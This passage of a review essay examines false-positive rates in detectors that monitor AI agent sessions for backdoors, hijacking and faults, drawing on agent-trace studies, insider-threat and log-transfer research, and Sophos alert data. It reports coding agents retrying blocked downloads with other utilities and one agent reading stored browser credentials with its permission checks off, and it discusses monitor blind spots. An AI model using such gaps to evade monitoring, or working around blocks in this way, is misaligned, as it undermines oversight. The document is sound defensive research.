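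The vote fails because only one of the six detectors was trained on the model behind any given session. The other five are close to guessing, and they can outvote it. Suppose the trained detector is right 92.7% of the time and each of the others 49.2%, their errors are independent, and a coin toss settles ties. The majority would then be right about 62% of the time, almost exactly what Sanna measured.

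Pooled training does much better because a single forest is trained on data from all six models. In the last approach, Sanna added the model's name as a 52nd feature. A decision tree can then split on the model first and use a different cut-off for each. In the earlier example, a detector given the agent's identity can flag a 0.6-second pause for agent A but not for agent B, so it can avoid false positives without giving up recall.

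However, including the model's name added only 0.8 percentage points, or about two sessions out of 240 on test sets of 40 traces per model. The forest may already be able to infer the model from its timings. The results therefore support pooling but give little reason to prefer the version that uses the model's name.

The main weakness of the pooled test is that it only included models from the training data. The single-model detectors reached 49.2% on models they had never seen, while the pooled detector reached 89.8% on models it had trained on. The comparison shows that one detector can cover six known models, which is useful, but not whether it would work on a new one. Testing that would require training a detector on five models and evaluating it on the sixth, with each model left out in turn.

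A detector that uses the model's name could do worse on a new model because the new name, like the unknown tool names in Abbasi and colleagues' experiments, wasn't in its training data. Sanna acknowledges that his approach can't protect a new model until someone has collected traces from it, and he recommends collecting at least 100 before deployment. The approach also fails if a routing service hides which model answered. He recommends plain pooled training to organisations that often add models, because it needs little retraining, but his experiments don't show how well it works on a new model before any retraining.

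More than the model may have changed. Sanna reached all six models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to different providers, so each model ran on its own provider's servers. He notes that the timings may reflect hardware, network delays and server load as well as the model. Moving a model to faster servers could make it look unfamiliar even to a detector trained on its earlier traces.

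### False alerts when backdoors are rare

Sanna considers a company that runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, 1% of them backdoored. At 93% recall, the identity-aware detector finds 93 of the 100 backdoored sessions. At an FPR of 7.1%, it also flags about 703 of the 9,900 harmless ones. So 93 of about 796 alerts are real, a precision of about 12%. Sanna gives the same number of false alerts but attributes it to "92.9% precision", a figure that holds only when half of the sessions are backdoored. At ten minutes per alert, reading the false ones would take about 117 hours a day, which is full-time work for about fifteen analysts.

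These alerts would be spread very unevenly across models. Sanna reports precision and recall for each model, and with equal class sizes the FPR is recall × (1 − precision) / precision. The table gives each model's implied FPR and what its precision would be if 1% of sessions were backdoored.

| Model | Recall | Implied FPR | Precision at 1% backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 85.0% | 22% | 4% |
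| Grok 4.1 | 90.5% | 9% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.0% | 6% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.5% | 5% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100.0% | 2% | 33% |
| Llama 4 | 100.0% | 0% | 100% |

A company that used only GPT-5.1 would get about 25 false alerts for each real one, although the detector's average looks respectable. The figures for individual models are rough because each model had only about 20 harmless test traces, so even Llama's perfect score is compatible with a true FPR above 10%. The per-model results also imply an overall accuracy of about 93%, not the reported 90.6%, a gap larger than the benefit of adding the model's name.

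### A held-out task area

*TrajAD* tests its detector on a task area that is entirely new to it. The detector looks for faults in the agent's own work rather than attacks. Its training data start from 34,436 expert traces in mathematics, reasoning, coding, web navigation and embodied tasks, in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated world.

To create a faulty version of a trace, the researchers altered one step, usually in the middle, and had a language model write the rest of the session as if the mistake had happened. About a third of the faults make the task fail, a third add pointless steps such as loops, and a third have the agent carry on when the task is impossible or already finished. Because the researchers chose which step to alter, they knew the label and location of each fault without further annotation. They paired 31,742 faulty traces with their originals. In a sample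 of 500, human reviewers agreed with the type of fault 96.2% of the time and its location 94.5% of the time.

The detector is Qwen3-4B, a small language model, fine-tuned to read a trace, then write a verdict and the number of the first faulty step. Fine-tuning adds two small matrices, A and B, to the original weights W₀, so that a layer computes (W₀ + BA)x instead of W₀x. Training adjusts only A and B to make the correct verdict and step number more probable.

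For the transfer test, the researchers trained a version of the detector on the other four areas and tested it on the embodied tasks. They measured detection by macro-F1, which averages the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for faulty traces with the F1 score for normal ones. A location counted as correct only if the detector named the exact step and described the error in roughly the right words.

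| Training data | Detection (macro-F1) | Location correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-4B) | 70.9% | 11.5% |
| Four other areas | 83.1% | 38.3% |
| All five areas | 83.8% | 52.5% |

Training on the other areas gave 94% of the improvement in detection that training on all five did, but only 65% of the improvement in locating the first wrong step. Some signs of trouble, such as repeated actions or ignored errors, probably look much the same everywhere, while finding that step takes more knowledge of the particular environment. The detection result matters most for a system that only raises alerts, but *TrajAD* is meant to send the agent back to the step before the error, and on an unfamiliar kind of task it would often choose the wrong step.

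The detection result may be partly due to how the researchers made the data. They used the same method to create the faults in all five areas, and each faulty trace contains a stretch after the altered step that a language model wrote. A detector that detected the change of writer could transfer well without recognising faults. AgentDrift's short tool results raise the same concern.

If the detector misclassifies normal and faulty traces equally often, a macro-F1 of 83% on a balanced test set means that it flags about one normal trace in six. At that rate, only about 5% of alerts would be real if 1% of sessions were faulty. The share would be higher if faults were more common, and ordinary faults are probably more common than attacks.

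Detection improved as the training set grew from 10,000 to 50,000 traces, reaching 85.3%, then fell to 81.8% at 60,000. The researchers attribute the fall to negative transfer, where some of the data made the detector worse at other tasks. Given this 3.5-point drop, the 0.7-point gap between training on four areas and on five is too small to read much into. The researchers held out only the embodied tasks, so the result could be different for web navigation or coding.

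### A held-out agent model

*OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) held out a model instead of a task area, which is close to the test missing from Sanna's study. Three of the researchers also worked on *TrajAD*, so the two results aren't fully independent. This time the traces come from 31,264 real sessions of OpenClaw, a software framework for agents, running six openly available models on tasks from a tool-use benchmark.

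The faults are again the agent's own. In some sessions it saves a file before resolving an ambiguity in the request, and in others it sees an error and goes on to riskier actions. An agent can still finish its task despite such faults, which Liu and colleagues found in 9.3% of the sessions that passed the benchmark's own check.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote the labels. Two people independently labelled 300 test sessions and settled their disagreements, and the model's labels matched theirs on 280. The people found only 25 faulty sessions, so calling every session normal would have matched on 275, and the agreement is therefore limited evidence that the model's labels are accurate.

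Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a medium-sized language model, on about 9,800 traces from all six agent models. They compared it with the original Gemma and GPT-5.4, neither of which was trained for the task. The test set had 2,646 sessions, 14.8% of them faulty. The FPRs for the two comparison models are calculated from their reported precision and recall.

| Detector | Recall | FPR |
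|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma 3 12B | 81% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 35% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B | 81% | 7% |

Training cut false positives to a sixth with no loss of recall. But part of the problem was that the untrained models hadn't been told which behaviour the researchers counted as a fault. The reported scores imply that another untrained model, MiniMax-M3, raised about 76 false alerts on the 300 human-labelled sessions. With a written guide to the types of fault in its prompt, it raised about 21 and found more of the faults. The fine-tuned Gemma raised about 26.

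For the held-out test, Liu and colleagues retrained the detector on data from only the other five models and tested it on 455 gpt-oss-20B sessions. None of those five models comes from OpenAI, which made gpt-oss-20B, so the training data included no closely related model. F1 was 0.767, compared with 0.793 when gpt-oss-20B was in the training data. The detector flagged 16.0% of the sessions, the same share that were labelled faulty.

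Although the percentages match, the detector flagged some of the wrong sessions. If it flagged 73 sessions and 73 were faulty, an F1 of 0.767 means that 56 of its alerts were correct, 17 were false, and it missed 17 faulty sessions. Since 382 sessions were normal, the false positive rate was about 4.5%. This is the best evidence so far that pooling can keep false positives low on a new model.

The test is narrow, though, because it used a single training run and the same tasks, tools and framework for all the models. Even with all six models in training, F1 ranged from 0.633 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.810 for one of the Qwen models, so a different held-out model might have given a worse result. Liu and colleagues also used the test set to help choose how long to train, which may have inflated the scores somewhat. They caution that their results don't establish accuracy in organisations with their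 own tools or longer workflows.

### Is it the variety that helps?

Sanna's detectors failed on new models, while the performance of Liu and colleagues' detector barely dropped on one. This difference can't be attributed to the variety of training models alone. Sanna trained on one model at a time and Liu and colleagues on five, but Liu and colleagues' detector also had about sixty times as many training traces, and it read the text of each step, including the agent's reasoning, instead of timings and counts. To isolate the effect of variety, researchers would have to train the same detector on equal numbers of traces from one model and from five. *TrajAD* also lacks such a comparison, because its baseline is a model with no training for the task.

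The two more encouraging studies also concern faults, which nobody is trying to hide, but an attacker can choose actions that look ordinary in any of the pooled domains. The evidence on attacks is more mixed. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) used runs from five models and two sets of tools. Its detector raised false alarms on only about 1% of the runs without injected code, but transfer from one set of tools to the other became much harder once the researchers removed the most obvious traces of the attack. Some of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on four AgentDrift domains likewise raised too many alerts on the fifth.

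Even when the pool includes the new domain, the share of data from that domain can matter. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes a detector that uses the internal activations of the agents' models. The researchers first trained it on harmless traces from a question-answering dataset, then added harmless traces from a new domain. Performance recovered sharply only when there were as many new traces as old ones in one test, and twice as many in another. A few sessions from a new agent may therefore make little difference in a large pool, unless designers give them extra weight.

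A shared detector also may not beat a specialised one on familiar data. In the neighbouring field of time-series monitoring, *AnomaMind* (2026) compared one model trained jointly on four datasets with a separate model for each. The joint model did better on some datasets and worse on others.

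## The case for borrowing data from employee records and system logs

Pooled training needs traces from many agents, and these are scarce. Sanna obtained 1,198 traces from six models. A company with a thousand employees records that many employee workdays within two days, and its servers produce far more records. Some researchers therefore want to train detectors on these older kinds of records and apply the detectors to agents.

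The records come from two established fields. Insider-threat detection looks for employees who misuse their access and for outsiders who have taken over an employee's account. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to model how each user normally works and flag departures from that pattern. Log-based anomaly detection looks for faults in file systems, supercomputers and cloud platforms by analysing the messages these systems write as they run. Both fields face much the same problem as agent monitoring, which is that harmless records are plentiful, bad ones are few and hardly any are labelled.

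An agent also resembles an employee in what it can do. It holds valid credentials, and its work requires the same actions that stealing data would. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended) can pose a risk to a government agency that is functionally indistinguishable from that of a human insider. The paper recommends that governments extend their existing staff monitoring to such models.

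A person and an agent can pose the same risk but leave very different records. A detector trained on employee data can transfer to agents without raising false alarms only if harmless agents also look like harmless employees in the features it uses.

### Putting employees and agents in one set of features

Insider-threat researchers usually start by counting events. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025), for example, turns each employee session into 35 features, most of which record how many times the employee did a particular thing. Counts make it possible to describe a person and an agent in the same terms, as in this invented example:

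| Shared feature | Employee log | Agent trace |
|---|---|---|
| Files read | Documents opened | Calls to file-reading tools |
| Outside contacts | Emails to other companies | Messages or uploads to outside addresses |
| Pace | Actions per hour | Tool calls per hour |
| Night activity | Log-ins after 8 pm | Sessions started after 8 pm |

A schema like this avoids one cause of false positives. Abbasi and colleagues' detectors failed partly because they had no trained values for unknown tool names. With the schema, a new file-reading tool would add to the existing "files read" count. However, somebody has to assign each new tool to the right category, and the same number can mean different things for employees and agents. A log-in at 3 am is unusual for most office workers but is not a warning sign for an agent that runs on a schedule.

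In a 2026 preprint, Rimal tested the idea with a "Unified Behavioural Feature Schema" for employee activity logs and agent traces. He applied an isolation forest, an autoencoder for sequences, and deep clustering across five domains. Deep clustering uses a neural network to group similar records, so that a record far from every group looks abnormal.

According to the abstract, an isolation forest trained on 329,000 user-days (one user-day is one employee's activity on one day) retained 97% of its detection power on agent traces. The abstract also reports 104.8% retention on benchmarks of tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools, which means the transferred detector did better than one trained on the benchmarks themselves.

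These results are surprising because insider-threat detectors transfer poorly even between groups of people. Organisations differ in roles, workflows and rules, and *Rising From the Ashes* notes that a detector trained on one company's users rarely transfers directly to another.

### What retention measures

Retention is the transferred detector's performance on the new domain divided by the performance of a detector trained on that domain. The abstract doesn't say which performance measure the ratio uses, but AUROC is likely, since it reports other results that way. Some invented figures show how the ratio behaves:

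| Local detector's AUROC | Transferred detector's AUROC | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.873 | 97% |
| 0.62 | 0.65 | 104.8% |
| 0.52 | 0.50 | 96% |

In the last row, the transferred detector performs no better than chance, but its retention is almost as high as in the first row. Retention is therefore informative only alongside the local detector's own score, which the abstract doesn't give. Retention above 100% may mean that employee records are an unusually good training set, or that the local detector was weak, perhaps because it was trained on few traces.

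In its usual configuration, an isolation forest builds each of its 100 trees from 256 training points, so at most 25,600 of the 329,000 user-days would affect the detector. The variety of user-days probably matters more than their number.

Retention doesn't measure the false positive rate either, since a detector could keep its full AUROC and still score every harmless agent session above a threshold set on employee data.

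An isolation forest is particularly prone to this. Its cuts all fall within the range of its training data, so they can't separate values above that range from each other. Suppose the busiest employee in the training data opened 300 files in a day. An agent that reads 400 files for a harmless audit then looks as extreme on that feature as a hijacked agent that copies 40,000. The forest can separate them only on features where agents stay within the human range. Rimal's schema may keep most features in that range, but the abstract gives no false positive rate to show whether it does.

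Rimal's employee data may also be synthetic. The abstract doesn't name the dataset, but much of the research on insider threats uses the synthetic CERT dataset. If Rimal used it too, the 97% describes transfer from simulated people to agents. *The Cert Dataset Decade* (2026), a review of the research that uses CERT, warns practitioners about detectors validated only on simplified benchmarks and recommends testing them with extremely rare attacks. It also found that the choice of features affects detection more than model complexity does, which supports Rimal's decision to concentrate on the schema.

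One of his results shows how misleading synthetic data can be. He tested the detectors on synthetic attacks modelled on a list of agent risks from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software vulnerabilities. The AUROC for tool misuse was about 0.52, barely better than chance. On 500 traces from ATBench, a benchmark of agent behaviour that he treats as real data, the AUROC for the same kind of attack was between 0.81 and 0.94.

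Rimal blames the low figure on a circular method. If a researcher decides in advance which features an attack will change and generates data to match, the test mostly measures that decision. Here the method made a detector look worse than it was, but it could just as easily make one look better. Rimal also warns that blind spots transfer along with the detectors, but the abstract names only one, tool misuse, and it disappeared in his follow-up test.

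### What happens when agents meet rules written for people

Evidence from computers in everyday use is less encouraging. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines a week of alerts from June 2026 on the company's customers' Windows machines. Sophos' security software uses rules that describe how human attackers behave, and coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor now trigger several of these rules.

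| Rule | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Creds_3b | Claude Code used a browser-automation add-on, which decrypted data saved by the browser |
| Lateral_1b and Exec_5a | Codex used built-in Windows utilities to try to download a Python installer |
| Exec_16a | Agents wrote commands with text formatting that resembled an old trick for disguising malicious code |
| Persist_2a | Cursor wrote a script into the folder of programs that run at start-up |

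The Codex case shows the problem most clearly. The agent tried to download an installer from Python's official website with `certutil`, a Windows utility that attackers often use for downloads, and the software blocked it. The agent tried several variations, and three seconds after the last one it switched to another utility, `bitsadmin`, which the software also blocked. When a person tries one tool after another like this, it is a good sign of an intruder, but Sophos says that harmless agents now do it routinely.

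Suppose a rule raises an alert whenever a session switches to a second download tool after a block. Using invented rates, suppose also that 1% of sessions are attacks and 10% of attacks trigger the rule. If 0.01% of harmless employee sessions also trigger it, about 91% of the alerts are real. If the harmless sessions come from agents instead and 1% of them trigger it, only about 9% of the alerts are real, even though the attacks are the same. An anomaly detector trained on employee sessions would have the same weakness, because the behaviour is rare in its training data.

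Sophos measured each category's share of the alerts by counting the machines affected. Among alerts that blocked an action, 56.2% concerned access to passwords and other credentials, and 28.8% concerned running suspicious commands. Sophos gives no absolute counts. The smallest numbers that fit these shares are 41 and 21 out of 73, so the sample may be very small, though larger numbers also fit. It also doesn't say how many machines ran agents without an alert, so nobody can calculate a false positive rate from the data. Sophos describes the work as a first pass, and a single week of data can't support its remark that "the trend line is clear".

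Some of the alerts may be worth keeping. In one case, Claude was running with its permission checks switched off when it closed the browser's processes and ran a script that read the browser's stored credentials. Sophos argues that rules should keep blocking actions like this, whoever performs them, but that other rules need adjusting for agents. It has already adjusted one rule, Exec_16a, which is more than five years old.

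This suggests using human records more narrowly, to train a detector to recognise actions that are dangerous in themselves, such as extracting saved passwords. The records are a poor guide to how fast, how persistently or at what hours a harmless agent works.

### How log monitors move between systems

Researchers who monitor computer systems have spent years moving detectors from one system to another. In some ways, system logs resemble agent traces more closely than employee records do. Each event in a log has a fixed part ("Receiving block") and variable details (the block's number and address), much as a tool call has a name and arguments. Software groups these events into sequences, which are comparable to sessions.

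An established system has plenty of labelled logs and a new one has few or none, so the main question is what a method needs from the new system:

| Method | How it works | Needed from the new system |
|---|---|---|
| LogTransfer | Trains a network on the old system, shares part of it with the new one, then fine-tunes it | Labelled normal and anomalous sessions |
| LogTAD | Encodes normal sessions from both systems near one common centre and scores a session by its distance from it | Normal sessions |
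| MetaLog | Practises on many small tasks so that it can adapt from a few examples | A few labelled sessions of both kinds |
| ZeroLog | Learns features that don't reveal which system a session came from | Unlabelled sessions |
| LogAction | Trains on the old system, then selects sessions from the new one for people to label | Labels for about 2% of sessions |

*ZeroLog* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these methods, and *LogAction* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2025) and *LogICL* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran similar comparisons. All three used logs from computer systems rather than agent traces, and their anomalies were mostly faults that nobody was trying to hide. The experiments show what transfer requires, but not how well it would work on agents.

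### ZeroLog step by step

ZeroLog has the most attractive premise for a new agent because it needs no labels from the new system. It converts each log event into an embedding of 300 numbers, using the same method for the new system and the one it learns from. A neural network called the feature extractor then turns the sequence of embeddings into a summary of the session.

Two classifiers then use the summary. The anomaly classifier learns from the old system's labels to separate normal sessions from anomalous ones. The domain classifier tries to tell which system a session came from. The feature extractor learns to help the anomaly classifier and to defeat the domain classifier, so that it keeps signs of trouble and discards whatever is peculiar to one system. In symbols, training solves

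min over the extractor, max over the domain classifier, of γ·L_c + β·L_ad

where L_c is the anomaly classifier's error on the old system's labelled sessions, and γ and β set the balance between the two aims. The domain term is

L_ad = log d(old) + log(1 − d(new))

where d is the domain classifier's estimate of the probability that a session came from the old system. If it gives 0.9 for an old session and 0.1 for a new one, L_ad is about −0.21. If it can only guess and gives 0.5 for both, L_ad is about −1.39, which is the value the extractor aims for.

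Zhao and colleagues add meta-learning, which trains the extractor to adapt well rather than only to fit the data it has. In each round, the program makes a trial update to the extractor using one batch of sessions. It then measures the adjusted extractor's error on another batch from the new system and updates the original extractor to reduce that error.

The test logs came from HDFS (a distributed file system), BGL (a supercomputer) and OpenStack (a cloud platform). Each cell in the table gives precision, then recall, in percent. LogRobust is an ordinary classifier trained on one system and applied unchanged to another.

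| Detector | Labels from the new system | HDFS → BGL | BGL → HDFS | OpenStack → HDFS | OpenStack → BGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogRobust | None | 39 / 94 | 2 / 62 | 0.6 / 61 | 34 / 57 |
| MetaLog | Normal only | 65 / 4 | 100 / 28 | 97 / 19 | 100 / 2 |
| MetaLog | Normal and 1% of anomalies | 97 / 89 | 89 / 75 | 97 / 62 | 100 / 70 |
| ZeroLog | None | 83 / 89 | 83 / 79 | 76 / 85 | 74 / 81 |

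LogRobust raised about 158 false alerts for every real one when it was trained on OpenStack logs and applied to HDFS logs without adaptation. When Zhao and colleagues trained it on labelled HDFS logs instead, its precision was 83% and its recall 99%, so the method itself was sound.

MetaLog, by contrast, raised few false alerts when it had only normal examples from the new system, but it missed at least 72% of the anomalies. Poor transfer can therefore make a detector either raise too many false alerts or miss too many anomalies, as Abbasi and colleagues also found with unknown tools.

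ZeroLog did far better than either, with F1 scores from 78% to 86%. LogTransfer and LogTAD, which had some labels from the new system, scored between 60% and 76%.

### The hidden cost of "no labels"

ZeroLog's results depend on a training sample that a real deployment couldn't assemble without already knowing which sessions were anomalous. Zhao and colleagues trained ZeroLog on unlabelled sessions from the new system, about half of which were anomalous. For HDFS, they used all 16,838 anomalies and a similar number of normal sessions, although only 2.9% of HDFS sessions are anomalous. Any HDFS anomalies in the test data were presumably also in the training data, without labels.

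The balance matters because the method pushes the classifier towards flagging the same share of sessions in both systems. Suppose that half of the old system's sessions are anomalous and the classifier identifies them perfectly. If the extractor makes the two systems' features indistinguishable, the classifier will also flag half of the new system's sessions. Those flags can be correct if half of the new sessions are anomalous, but if only 1% are attacks, at least 49 of every 99 harmless sessions will trigger an alert.

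Training rarely reaches perfect alignment, so the real effect would be smaller. An engineer could also reduce it by adjusting the old system's data so that its share of anomalies is closer to the share expected in the new system. But nobody knows that share for agents, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test what happens when the two systems' shares differ in their main experiments.

Ye and colleagues point out that an extractor that removes everything specific to one system may also remove signs of failure, because different systems log failures in different words. For example, HDFS reports a lost block, while BGL reports a full file system. For agents, the name of a payment tool is specific to banking, but it may also be the best evidence that a stolen session is about to do harm.

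ZeroLog's false positive rate is also uncertain, because Zhao and colleagues report precision and recall instead. For the BGL-to-HDFS transfer, those scores imply a rate of about 0.5% if 2.9% of the test sessions were anomalous, but about 16% if half were. The lower figure is more likely, because LogRobust's precision of 0.6% on HDFS would be impossible if half the sessions were anomalous, and the researchers probably tested both methods on the same sessions.

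### Harmless events that the detector has never seen

Ye and colleagues made their tests more realistic by keeping the logs in time order. They gave each detector only the first 5,000 sessions from the new system and tested it on all the later ones. A random split would let a detector train on sessions from the same period as the test.

With this change, LogTransfer labelled everything normal in three of four transfers, so its F1 was zero in those three. Ye and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of anomalies, since LogTransfer needs about 300 from the new system. That explains its failure on Liberty, a supercomputer whose first 5,000 sessions contained no anomalies, but not its failure on BGL, which had 617.

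LogGPT's failure is the most relevant to false positives, although LogGPT isn't a transfer method. It learns from normal sessions of the system it will monitor, predicts the next event and flags surprising events as anomalies. Its recall was about 90% on all three supercomputers, but it also flagged legitimate events that weren't in the first 5,000 sessions, and systems keep producing such events.

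The table compares it with LogICL, Ye and colleagues' own method. For each session, LogICL finds eight labelled examples from the old and new systems that should help a language model, then asks the model whether the session is normal. The false positive rates are calculated from the reported precision and recall and the number of anomalies in each test set.

| New system | Anomalous share of test | LogGPT precision | LogGPT FPR | LogICL precision | LogICL FPR |
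|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | 21% | 31% | 56% | 70% | 9% |
| Thunderbird | 31% | 51% | 39% | 91% | 4% |
| Liberty | 68% | 75% | 63% | 74% | 63% |

LogGPT had its best precision on Liberty, where it also had its worst false positive rate (FPR). Most Liberty sessions were anomalous, so even indiscriminate alerts were usually right. LogICL avoided most of the false alerts on BGL and Thunderbird, but on Liberty it did no better than LogGPT when its examples came from BGL. With examples from Thunderbird, its FPR on Liberty was still about 43%, though its F1 was 85%. A borrowed detector can therefore score well on F1, the field's standard measure, while flagging nearly half of the harmless sessions.

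The similarity between systems also mattered. In a harder test, Ye and colleagues gave LogICL no data from the new system. Its F1 was 66% to 76% in three of four transfers between supercomputers and 37% in the other. It was 35% on HDFS, a different kind of system. An employee's workday and an agent's tool calls arguably differ more than HDFS and a supercomputer do.

### Choosing a few sessions to label

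Duan and colleagues accept that some labels from the new system are necessary and try to get the most from each one. LogAction starts with a classifier trained on the old system, then selects two groups of sessions from the new system for people to label: those least like anything in the old system and those the classifier is least certain about. It then retrains the classifier on the new labels. Duan and colleagues report an average F1 of 93% across six pairs of systems, with labels for only 2% of the data.

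An organisation with 10,000 agent sessions would need to read 200 of them to cover 2%. If 1% of sessions were attacks, a random 200 would contain about two. LogAction's selection should include more of the attacks that look strange. It also includes unfamiliar but harmless sessions, which a reviewer can use to teach the classifier not to flag them. It would probably miss a hijacked session that closely resembled normal work in the old system, because the classifier would already rate that session as harmless with high confidence.

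## The case for training on unusual but harmless behaviour

Collections of harmless training examples consist mostly of behaviour that is frequent and easy to label, so they contain little that is rare or complicated. Many attacks are both, and a classifier trained on such data can learn to treat rarity itself as a sign of attack. Adding unusual sessions that reviewers have marked as harmless should prevent this. The choice of harmless examples would then matter more than their number, and a thousand unusual ones may prevent more false positives than a million routine ones.

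### Sophos' search for rare, harmless commands

The most detailed example comes from ordinary computer security. In *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*, Gelman and Bergeron (2025) set out to improve a classifier of command lines, the text instructions that people and programs give to an operating system. Sophos' customers produce about 50 million different command lines a day, too many for an anomaly detector to monitor alone. The anomaly score in *SENTINEL* (2026), another command-line detector, flags about 5% of harmless commands at its chosen threshold. At Sophos' volume, that rate would produce about 2.5 million false alerts a day.

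Gelman and Bergeron therefore used anomaly detectors to choose training data instead of raising alerts. Their method has five steps:

1. Convert each command line into numbers. One version calculated hand-designed features for all 50 million lines, such as how random the characters looked and whether the command resembled password theft. A cheaper version sampled 4 million lines a day and used embeddings from a model trained on code.
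2. Pick out unusual lines with three detectors. These were an isolation forest, a clustering method that measures the distance from a cluster's centre, and principal component analysis, which compresses the data and measures how badly it reconstructs each line.
3. Remove near-duplicates, because many unusual commands differed only in a parameter or a variable name.
4. Ask a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to label each remaining line as harmless or malicious.
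5. Add the harmless lines to the training data of a separate classifier.

They ran this on data from January 2025 and added the results to two existing training sets. The labels in one set came from simple text-matching rules, while the other combined such rules with customer data, past investigations and tests in isolated environments. They then tested the classifiers on commands from the following three weeks and on a harder, expert-labelled set drawn partly from real incidents. The table gives the area under the curve, presumably the AUROC.

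| Training data | Expert-labelled set | Following three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.7072 | 0.9988 |
| Rules + harmless anomalies, full version | 0.7689 | 0.9990 |
| Rules + harmless anomalies, cheaper version | 0.7077 | 0.9995 |
| Combined sources | 0.6138 | 0.9979 |
| Combined sources + harmless anomalies, full version | 0.8935 | 0.9990 |
| Combined sources + harmless anomalies, cheaper version | 0.8063 | 0.9988 |

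Adding harmless anomalies to the combined sources produced the largest gain. The classifier had ranked a malicious command above a harmless one 61% of the time on the expert-labelled set, and this rose to 89% even though the new data contained no attacks. The test on later commands did not reveal the original weakness, because every classifier scored close to perfect on it.

Gelman and Bergeron say that the method "significantly reduces false-positive rates", but they don't report the rate before or after the change. Better ranking can lower the rate at the same recall, but how much depends on the threshold.

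The results also only partly support the claim that the choice of data matters more than the amount. The combined sources reflect a more mature labelling process than the rules, but training on them gave worse results on the expert-labelled set until the harmless anomalies were added. That suggests the combined sources lacked a particular kind of data. However, Gelman and Bergeron didn't report the effect of adding the same number of randomly chosen harmless commands instead, which would settle the question. The scaled-down version barely helped the rules-based classifier, and it's unclear whether the smaller sample or the different features were to blame.

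Using an anomaly detector to choose training examples is an older idea. *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (2021) used one to help select commands for a security analyst to label, five at a time in one experiment. A language model can label far more, but the method then depends on the quality of the model's labels.

### Why agent sessions are harder to label

Analysts at Sophos checked a full week of anomalies and found that nearly 100% of o3-mini's "harmless" labels were correct. This test is easier to pass if nearly all unusual commands are harmless anyway. Any attack that o3-mini mislabels as harmless becomes a training example of harmless behaviour.

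A language model made the opposite mistake with agent traces. Pinjari and Saint-Germain asked Llama 3.3 70B, which had also written AgentDrift, to review every trace against a checklist. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, typically because they contained "suspicious content". The researchers read a sample themselves and confirmed that the model had rejected harmless traces.

In a pipeline like Sophos', a labeller with this bias would discard nearly all the most useful examples or add them to the training data as attacks. The usual check, which measures the precision of the harmless labels, might not reveal the problem, because the few sessions labelled harmless would probably be harmless.

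The reviewer's task was broader than choosing between harmless and malicious. The reviewer also rejected most of the genuine attacks, sometimes for being too obvious. A newer model with an improved prompt might do much better. Sophos' *Three-headed dogs and long tails*, a preview of a talk given in August 2026, describes a later version of the method that uses two prompts, one leaning towards "malicious" and one towards "harmless". Sophos reports high precision for both labels on three types of data, but the preview gives no figures.

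The command-line result may also not apply to agents for other reasons. An expert can often judge a command line by itself, but whether a tool call is right can depend on what the user asked for. Forwarding a report to an audit address is harmless if the address belongs to the user's company and the user wanted it sent. A labeller therefore needs the request and some knowledge of the user's contacts as well as the trace. Few organisations have close to 50 million agent sessions a day to search for rare harmless ones. Gelman and Bergeron also tested their classifiers on the same kind of data they had trained on, so the experiment doesn't show that harmless anomalies from one domain prevent false positives in another.

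The method applies most directly to the commands that coding agents run on employees' computers. These commands are rare in older data, often harmless, and in the format the method was built for. They already trigger some of Sophos' rules for detecting human attackers.

### Hiding tool names during training

Abbasi and colleagues made sessions unfamiliar without collecting new ones. While training a version of their sequence model, they gave each tool name a 0.2 probability of being replaced with "unknown". They did this in both harmless and attacked traces, so that an unknown tool would not in itself be evidence of an attack. Training also gave this version a meaningful value for unknown tools, which the original lacked.

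In a session with five calls, the chance that at least one name is hidden is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The chance that all five are hidden is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. The model therefore trains on many sessions with a few unknown tools, but almost none in which every tool is unknown.

The researchers then repeated the test in which they hid a growing share of the tool names:

| | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | FPR as coverage falls |
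|---|---|---|---|
| Original sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | Rises from 4.5% to 73.7% |
| Trained with hidden names | 0.943 | 0.794 | Stays between 5.3% and 7.0% |

The clearest evidence for the remedy is that a small change to training removed nearly all the extra false positives caused by missing tool names, with no measured drop in performance on familiar tools.

The new version only partly solves the problem. Its AUROC still falls by about 0.15, and with every name hidden it is lower than the behaviour-only regression's 0.830. This may be partly because too few training sessions contain only unknown tools. The paper doesn't report the new version's recall at low coverage. If recall fell while the false positive rate stayed flat, some of the improvement came with more missed attacks.

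For the combined regression, the researchers used a cruder version of the same idea, adding a second copy of every training session with all its tool counts set to zero. The next table shows how both changes affected AUROC when a whole domain and its tools were absent from training.

| | Medical | Banking | Web | Email | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | 0.639 | 0.736 | 0.726 | 0.671 | 0.695 |
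| Sequence model, hidden names | 0.747 | 0.848 | 0.870 | 0.766 | 0.811 |
| Combined regression | 0.745 | 0.828 | 0.862 | 0.739 | 0.814 |
| Combined regression, hidden counts | 0.797 | 0.853 | 0.894 | 0.777 | 0.847 |
| Behaviour-only regression | 0.808 | 0.854 | 0.896 | 0.792 | 0.852 |

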